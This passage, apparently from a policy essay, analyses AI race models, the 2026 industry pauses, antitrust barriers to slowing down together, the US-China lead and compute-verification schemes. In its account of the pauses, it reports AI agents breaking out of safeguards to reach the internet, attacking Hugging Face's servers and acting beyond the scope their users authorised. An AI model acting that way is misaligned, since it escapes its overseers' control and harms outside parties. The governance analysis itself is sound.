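Some experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whose title gives its main finding. In each round, safe development moves a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Whoever has gone further at the end gets 100 units, though winners risk a setback. One unsafe round is enough to beat an opponent who always plays safe. But two unsafe players earn 2 units each per round, two safe players earn only 1 each, and a setback hurts only the player who suffers it. The players therefore have no shared catastrophe to avoid, so the experiment is better evidence of how a race tempts people to take risks than of how they behave when everyone could lose.

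### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how teams trade safety for speed:

1. Each of n teams has a level of skill, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI.
4. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

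A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, teams do not care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

If teams know nobody's skill, including their own, they all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has only added danger. The two effects balance when

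s = μ / (e × n)

or teams choose total safety if the result is above 1. Safety therefore falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile.

If all competitors know each other's skill, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to be less safe than the leader by more than Δ. That stops being worthwhile once the leader has cut its safety to Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster if enmity is 1, and a 40% chance if it is 0.5.

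The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues when μ is 2.

| | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing more about teams' skill can make the race more dangerous. The risk is never higher when teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, than when they know more. Whether it is riskier for teams to know only their own skill or everyone's depends on the conditions. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 1, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own skill and 42% if they know everyone's. Extra teams can reduce the risk in one situation. If teams know only their own skill, μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5,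 going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because a larger field is more likely to contain a skilled winner who has no need to take risks.

The teams themselves lose by racing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's average payoff in this model. By that formula, two fully hostile teams who know everything get 0.29 each, but would get 0.50 each if both were totally safe. Both would gain from an enforceable agreement, but they can't make one in the model.

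The model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out other important features of competition between companies. Its teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, all are equally hostile, and only the winner's precautions count. Real companies release one AI model after another and can speed up if a rival breaks its word. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. In that model, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found.

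The two findings are easier to reconcile if information about rivals' capabilities is treated separately from information about how careful they are. A company that publishes a capability score, as OpenAI has done with perplexity, shows its rivals how close the race is. A company in an assurance game needs evidence that its rivals are being careful, which an embedded evaluator could provide without revealing how capable their models are.

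### What one company can achieve alone

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also built his own model. In it, three companies pass through a period that starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. In his main scenario, if the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%.

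That rule is much closer to a halt than to a modest slowdown. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, companies that take 69 months would be using about 0.06% of their compute for capability research, compared with 50% in the race. Cutting the share from 50% to 25% would add only about four months, because the companies' stock of chips keeps growing.

Companies in the model go too fast because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates and each wants to win the commercial prize. The first reason explains little. A company that discounts the future by 0.25% a month would accept a month's delay if its share of the cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added together) fell by 0.25 points. Because that share is a third of the industry's hazard, the total would have to fall by 0.75 points. At racing speed, a month's delay would reduce the total by 8.3 points, yet the companies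 still race. Gan attributes the rest of the excess speed to the prize. But he set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose to spend half of their compute on capabilities. He therefore assumed a fast race, and the model can't be evidence that one exists. The 75% is also a scenario figure, not an estimate.

Gan's comparison of policies is more useful. In it, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6% if every company must spend 25% of its compute on safety but can still race. He therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

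In his model, if one company adopted the common pace alone, its rivals would slow part of the way, and the industry would get part of the benefit. How rivals respond depends on how the prize is divided.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Companies have slowed down on their own several times this year.

| | Trigger | What stopped, and for how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, summer** | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Other training |
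| **OpenAI, August** | Signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, soon after the Hugging Face attack | Astra work that fell short of new security requirements, with a training pause of just over two weeks | Astra work that met the requirements |
| **OpenAI, September** | An internal model bypassed safeguards and reached the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | Work on less capable models |
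| **OpenAI, late September** | Poor results in safety tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | The public release planned for October | Sales of the earlier Astra |
| **Anthropic, November** | No incident | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models |

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's summer pause covered unreleased models and followed two incidents, one involving Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), described a narrower pause that covered evaluations by outsiders and the higher-risk environments in which models practise tasks.

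OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). A conditional commitment is supposed to make a company respond to test results in this way.

The pauses that followed break-ins and escapes are weaker evidence that companies can restrain themselves. A company whose agents have just attacked someone else's servers has to find the fault whatever its rivals are doing, if only to avoid being sued. Such pauses tend to end once engineers have fixed the fault, and the company then returns to its normal pace.

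Anthropic chose its November delay in advance. Amodei said no security incident or concern prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has used the time to set up restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. Some came from the teams that train new models, so the delay also took people away from capabilities work. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

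The companies have described only in general terms how these delays hurt their competitive position. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Tech Trenches, a critical blog, reports that Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei said probably lost the company much of a lead of several months.

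Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October.

*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a scenario posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a much more damaging pause, in which Anthropic stops after finding that several of its arguments for a model's safety have failed at once. In the scenario, the company loses perhaps $2 billion of its value a day, which would come to $84 billion over six weeks, or more than 5% of its value at listing. As the scenario describes the company's policy, Anthropic must delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or until its lead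 is gone. A two-month lead would then allow about two months of delay, and a rival that kept working would bring the end of the delay closer.

### Did rivals follow or take advantage?

Rival companies have matched each other's measures more readily when those measures require little sacrifice. On the day Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But when OpenAI published its own proposals on 30 November, hours after Anthropic announced its delay, it did not announce a matching delay.

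Google kept releasing models, including four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Anthropic. Google claims that the last of the four ranks first on one coding index. In August, while OpenAI was holding back some of its work on Astra, xAI released Grok 4.6 and Meta released Muse Glimmer, according to 9to5Mac and Hindustan Times. Meta postponed another Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September, but Zuckerberg cited that delay while arguing that companies don't need to slow down together.

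The companies that called for pacing also kept releasing products. OpenAI released Astra the same week Anthropic disclosed its summer pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, the month OpenAI stopped training its best models.

None of this shows that a company sped up because another had slowed down. Developers need months to train and test a model, so most of these models were probably well into development before the pauses began. A rival trying to exploit Anthropic's delay would put more chips into its own training between November and January, and outsiders might not notice until the new model came out. The record does suggest that when one company announces a pause of a few weeks, that is not enough to make the others stop.

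Rivals also can't easily be sure that a pause is happening. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own rivals, and says that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies have comparable standards.

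### Why an agreement might be illegal

Companies could agree on a pace and let someone check that they keep to it, but in the United States such an agreement could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly may qualify.

A company is free to delay its own model, but a pact with rivals could be illegal. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI chiede al Congresso USA se rallentare l’IA è legale* explains that antitrust law judges an agreement by its effect on the market, not its motives, so a court might treat a pact to slow AI as an agreement to limit supply. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The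 Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a better chance of defending a common safety test, since courts can weigh a technical standard's benefits against its effect on competition.

In September, Wired reported that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether coordinating an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according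 to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

These positions are compatible if the companies share what they learn about dangers and each decides for itself how fast to develop AI. The legal risk rises sharply once they discuss that pace with each other.

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) on behalf of subscribers across the country, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies made this agreement when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that subscribers will get less for their money. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. If ten million subscribers had each lost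 $20 worth of service, the companies would owe $600 million.

The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and praising an essay is not obviously a promise to do anything. Nobody named a speed or a date on 12 September. The companies still have reason to be careful in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, of inviting its rival to collude through remarks on a call with stock analysts, though the rival had not accepted.

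ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. They want each company to be accountable for its own safety. This approach suits dangers that mainly affect a careless company's own customers, but it is less effective against a shared catastrophe, because each company's customers would also suffer from its rivals' mistakes.

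### An exemption for talking about danger

Congress could settle the matter by creating a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that cooperate within set limits. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow one that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to steal their data. By mid-September the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to an unnamed source cited by NDTV Profit. Congress usually passes that bill in December.

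The exemption as described covers sharing information, not agreeing to slow down. It would help OpenAI warn Anthropic about a new way for agents to escape from a test, but it would not clearly protect them if they then agreed to stop training until both had fixed the problem.

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, which he saw as an attempt to keep out new competitors. His concern about broad exemptions is reasonable, because companies protected from antitrust law could also use a slowdown to spend less on research and keep prices high. A narrower exemption could limit this risk by covering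 only frontier training, expiring after a fixed time and requiring officials to approve each agreement.

### What companies can do without an agreement

A company can announce a delay, say what would lengthen it and leave its rivals to respond as they wish. Parallel behaviour is lawful if each company makes its own decision. This can work in an assurance game if the rivals are worried enough to want to be careful and can see that the first company has stopped. Separately hired evaluators could confirm the stop, but they would have to avoid passing one company's plans to another, because companies can also collude through a go-between.

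In the loosest version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, each company would decide for itself whether to pause after another company's model failed a test, so this version also needs no binding agreement. Versions that rely on an advance agreement carry more legal risk.

Sharing research might also help companies slow down together. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish every capability finding slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody can get ahead and each company's research makes its own models more dangerous as well as everyone else's. He acknowledges that real publication comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign competitors. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest sharing discoveries and running joint projects to reduce enmity. They also favour mergers to reduce the number of teams, but a merger between two leading AI companies would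 face its own antitrust objections.

Companies may also lobby together for a law. Antitrust law generally protects such lobbying, even when the proposed law would restrict competition. This is probably their most promising form of cooperation, because a legal limit would bind the sceptics and nobody would have to trust a rival's promise. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's larger plan puts international coordination first. OpenAI told lawmakers in September that it supported the Frontier Act and a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks. "Whatever we can get through," Lehane said. A federal limit would bind Meta and xAI as well as the companies that asked for it, but not a developer in China.

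## Whether rival states can agree and check compliance

American officials who oppose slowing AI development usually cite China. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's response to a question about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, because China might continue. How much advantage the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how far behind Chinese developers are and how quickly they could catch up.

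### How long an American lead would last

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, the best model has been American since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate for V4 was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

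Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag between Chinese and American models. Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model rarely matches the score of an earlier American one exactly. The blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American models score 150 in January and 156 in July, and a Chinese model scores 153 in October. The lag is three months if counted from the American model that scored just above it, and nine if counted from the one just below. A smooth line through the American scores reaches 153 in April, which gives a lag of six months.

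Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the gap between the US and China in AI had "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). But a small percentage difference in scores can still mean a long delay. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index is around 160 and rises by 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag is only about a 5% difference.

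Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese lag this year may be closer to four months than seven. But the same comparison gives an average gap of eight index points, which would take about seven months to close at the index's usual rate of increase.

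The table converts these lags into slowdowns, assuming that American companies slow down together and Chinese companies do not slow down. If the leader continues at a fraction v of its old speed, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − v) months.

| Estimate | Lag | Full stop that leaves a three-month lead | Half speed until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek on its V4 model** | 3 to 6 months | 0 to 3 months | 6 to 12 months |
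| **Open-weight models, Epoch AI** | 4 months | 1 month | 8 months |
| **Chinese models since 2023, Epoch AI** | 7 months | 4 months | 14 months |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI** | 8 months | 5 months | 16 months |

Other estimates fall in the same range. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in October that the United States was about six months ahead (The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026)). Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. By any of these estimates, the United States would keep its lead even if every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay. A six-month halt would use up most or all of it.

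All of these figures compare only models that people outside the companies can test. The Cipher Brief quoted Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, as saying that China has models outsiders cannot see. American companies have them too. If an American company delayed a release but kept developing, the measured gap would shrink even though the real gap stayed the same.

### Why catching up can take longer than the lag

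A lag describes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower may need more time than that to cover the same ground, especially if the leader got there with more chips or was accelerating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds another reason. A follower progresses partly by copying the leader, and as it closes in on a leader that has stopped, it has less left to copy. If the leader halts with a capability gap G, the follower's own research closes an amount a each month, and copying closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month, then the follower draws level after

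T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

Suppose δ is 13% and a follower is six months behind, with copying at first about four times as productive as its own research. The follower then needs 12 months to catch up. If either its own research or its copying is halved, it needs about 16 months.

However, Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario and worked backwards to find how much copying they implied, so the 12-month figure is not evidence about China.

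In the same model, if the leading country imposes a waiting period before new AI systems can assist AI research while the follower keeps racing, the leader is less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the overall chance of one rises. The waiting period slows the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. Requiring companies to spend a minimum share of compute on safety spreads the delay more evenly. The higher overall risk is a reason not to keep Amodei's waiting period in the United States alone for long, though that result depends on Gan's assumption that the follower takes less care.

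### Spending the lead or protecting it

People who agree about the size of America's lead over China draw opposite conclusions from it. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that the race is not so close that American companies must wait for China before slowing down for a month. Greenblatt's Plan C, in which the leading company uses much of its lead to work on safety, rests on the same idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*), although the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's.

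The two views are partly compatible. If a month of delay is most useful just before AI becomes dangerous, as Bostrom argues, the United States should keep its lead until then. But the government must then be willing to use that lead to slow development, and Bessent has not said when he would do so.

The lead may also matter less for ordinary military power than officials think. The Cipher Brief argues that a few months make little difference because armed forces take years to adopt new technology. That argument applies to better targeting software, but it would fail if a superintelligence could act without waiting for an army to adopt it.

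Export controls can gain time by slowing the rival. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has licensed some, including Nvidia's H200. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. Chinese laboratories are also short of money. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. In Gan's scenario, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

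Amodei's plan for pacing keeps the chip export controls, which makes his offer of cooperation harder for China to accept. The state-run Global Times called his September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, which would be harder for outsiders to count than imported ones.

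### Cooperation or sabotage

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to cooperate. A government might race because it believes superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Its rival can reach the same conclusion, and may prefer to start a war while it still has a chance of winning. A system strong enough to defeat a great power might also be strong enough to escape its owner's control, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Even if the winner kept control, the few people who commanded the system could overpower their own country's courts and legislature.

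If both governments accept these premises, they are in the same kind of assurance game as rival companies, and good verification could solve it.

The argument's main weakness is that both governments have to accept all of its premises. A leader who expects AI to be controllable and to bring a large advantage has reason to race and little to fear from winning. President Trump, who has called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, seems to think this way.

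In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect less trust between states. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with spying and covert tampering, move on to cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Fear of sabotage would restrain every state without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres away from cities.

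Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that AI lacks what makes nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress towards superintelligence happens inside computers and has no obvious line that a state must not cross. A state might start a war over an ordinary data centre if it struck early, or act too late if it waited for proof. Sabotage may also achieve little if the other side has copied the model elsewhere. OpenAI reportedly took nearly two weeks to notice what its own agents were doing in July, so a foreign intelligence service could easily miss the decisive moment.

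Sabotage and treaties both depend on knowing what the other side is doing. Under a treaty, states can also agree to help each other monitor compliance.

### What inspectors can check

Most work on verification starts from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, so Shavit proposed checking the chips in three steps:

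1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run. Inspectors choose chips at random, match their fingerprints to the records, and repeat short stretches of training to confirm that the records are genuine.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up an undeclared stock.

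Random checks work well against large runs. If a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a secret run, inspectors who examine 300 chips have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 1,000. If the run uses only 100 chips, they need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance.

The third step is the hardest, because inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. A large site would be hard to hide. A modern AI chip and its cooling use slightly more electricity than an average American home, so a cluster of 30,000 chips would need as much as a town, and satellites could see the building and its waste heat. But 1,000 chips would fit in a warehouse. At the speed per chip assumed earlier for the larger cluster, they would perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in Sanders and Casar's pause, in about nine and a half months. Reaching the Frontier Act's 10^26 would take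 almost eight years.

Later researchers added many other checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares measures from eight proposed agreements. It counts up to a hundred measures in a single source, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Imperfect layers can work well together. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, at least one of the six would catch it 98% of the time, and at least one of the three that rely on people would catch it 88% of the time.

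| Method | What it can catch | What escapes | Can states use it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip production and sales records** | Purchases for a large secret cluster | Smuggled chips and those sold before tracking began | Yes, with gaps |
| **Satellites and power records** | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites, and what any site is computing | Yes |
| **Inspectors on site** | Undeclared chips and false records | Sites they do not know about | Yes, if the host agrees |
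| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Secret projects and banned research | Small, loyal or heavily automated teams | Yes, but witnesses need protection |
| **Recording data that enters and leaves a cluster** | Undeclared work at a known site | Work anywhere else | No, still research |
| **Logs or meters inside chips** | Training above a limit | Older chips and successful tampering | No |

The most convenient ways to check compliance are also the furthest from ready. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes recording a data centre's traffic without relying on a processor that both sides trust, but inspectors would still need a way to tell from the records whether a developer had obeyed the rules. Other designs would make chips stop working unless they received a fresh licence. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), meters inside chips, mathematical proofs of compliant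 training, and checks that protect commercial secrets do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on. For now, states would have to let foreign inspectors into buildings that hold some of their most valuable secrets.

Research is harder to check than training. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict some research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could enforce such a rule. It divides restricted research into work that inspectors monitor and work that the treaty bans. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can do frontier research, so inspectors could monitor the chips and interview the people. Automation would make interviews less effective, because AI systems can replace the researchers who might have talked. But those systems also need chips, and they may leave records of everything they try.

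### How good detection has to be

A country does not need to be certain of getting caught to be deterred. Gan models a pause that both countries would like to break in secret. For each country, if both comply the outcome is worth 2.5, and if both race it is worth 1. A country that cheats without an answer from its rival gets 3.2. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Let m be the average number of discoveries a month while someone is cheating, and w the number of months in which a discovery still comes in time. The chance of catching a cheat is then 1 − e^(−mw), and complying pays if

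m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)] / w = 0.383/w

With a 12-month window, inspectors must take no more than 31 months on average to discover cheating. That gives them a 32% chance of discovering it within the window, which is enough to make cheating not worthwhile.

Both countries keep buying chips during the pause, so each year a country that cheats can reach the other's frozen level sooner, and inspectors have less time to catch it. In Gan's example, neither country would pay for inspections that find cheating in less than 18 months on average.

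| Time since the pause began | Time a cheat needs to catch up | Average time to discovery needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 12 months | 31 months |
| **12 months** | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| **24 months** | 5.7 months | 15 months |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If each side also does safety research and proves to the other that it has done so, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, and halving the cost of inspections extends it to month 31.8. Doubling that cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040.

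Gan's payoffs are invented, so none of these dates is a forecast. His standard of success is also low, since a country that cheated would still get away with it 68% of the time. By his formula, cutting that to 10% at the start would require inspections that discover cheating in about five months on average, and they would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement. A government that feared permanent defeat would probably refuse to sign without such protection. The better conclusion is that a long pause should also limit the growth of chip stocks, because that growth shortens the window in the model.

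A lasting agreement could greatly reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. In the same scenario, a 12-month pause by the leading country alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length cuts it to 27%. The leader cannot pause for longer on its own without losing its lead, but the two countries can pause together for 24 months, which cuts the chance to 7%. These results assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the chance after a 24-month joint pause is still 79%.

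### Checking a halt and checking a pace

A halt is easier to check than pacing but more dangerous to get wrong.

| | Halt | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| **What inspectors have to establish** | Nobody is training above the limit | How capable each model is, when its training ended and what the company used it for |
| **What a large training run means** | Someone broke the agreement | Nothing, if the developer declared it and waited |
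| **Access they need** | Chips, data centres and workloads | Internal research records as well |
| **What a cheat gains** | A lead that grows until someone notices | About one waiting period for each model |

Under a halt, companies would presumably keep serving customers with existing models, so inspectors would still have to distinguish this work from training. They could look at how chips communicate, because training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while small, separate groups of chips can handle many customers' questions.

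To verify compliance with a waiting period, inspectors would have to know whether a company's newest model had written code for the next one, which satellites and chip counts can't show. Embedded evaluators could find out inside an American company, but China is unlikely to give American evaluators an employee's access to DeepSeek, and the United States is unlikely to give Chinese evaluators the same access to Anthropic. The two countries could instead exchange reports from their own inspectors, but neither would have much reason to believe the other's reports.

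Imperfect checks are more tolerable for pacing than for a long halt. A country that secretly ignored a 60-day wait would gain at most 60 days on that model, which is less than most estimates of the American lead. A secret programme could run for years during a five-year halt.

### Washington and Beijing since September

Talks between the US and China have not reached such questions. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the White House, which now calls AI "super intelligence", announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese government's text calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said both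 countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

For the incident channel to work, each government would first have to require companies to report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The Frontier Act would require such reporting in the United States, but Congress has not passed it. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Such a warning could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither side would learn from it how fast the other was advancing.

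Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could later help them pace AI development, since a limit on capability needs a measure that both sides accept.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI and not to let AI conduct major military actions by itself. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government put the agreement in a written statement. Neither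 has described a way to check compliance. Trump said at the summit that the two countries would work together on "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

Chinese officials also talk about safety without offering to slow down. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should work together to prevent security risks, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). When Amodei called for pacing in September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. After American agencies said Chinese developers were extracting capabilities from Claude and GPT models, the commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Officials in Beijing can reasonably distrust a proposal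 to slow down together when it comes with controls meant to keep China behind.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they and other Chinese and Western researchers said that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, which comes close to a ban on full recursive self-improvement.

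Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

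## What past moratoria in science and weapons achieved

Rival governments once stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty, and biologists have stopped their own experiments several times. These cases are too few and too varied for estimating the odds that an AI agreement would hold. They are better evidence about who breaks a moratorium, how others find out, and whether anyone uses the time it provides.

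### Scientists who stopped their own work

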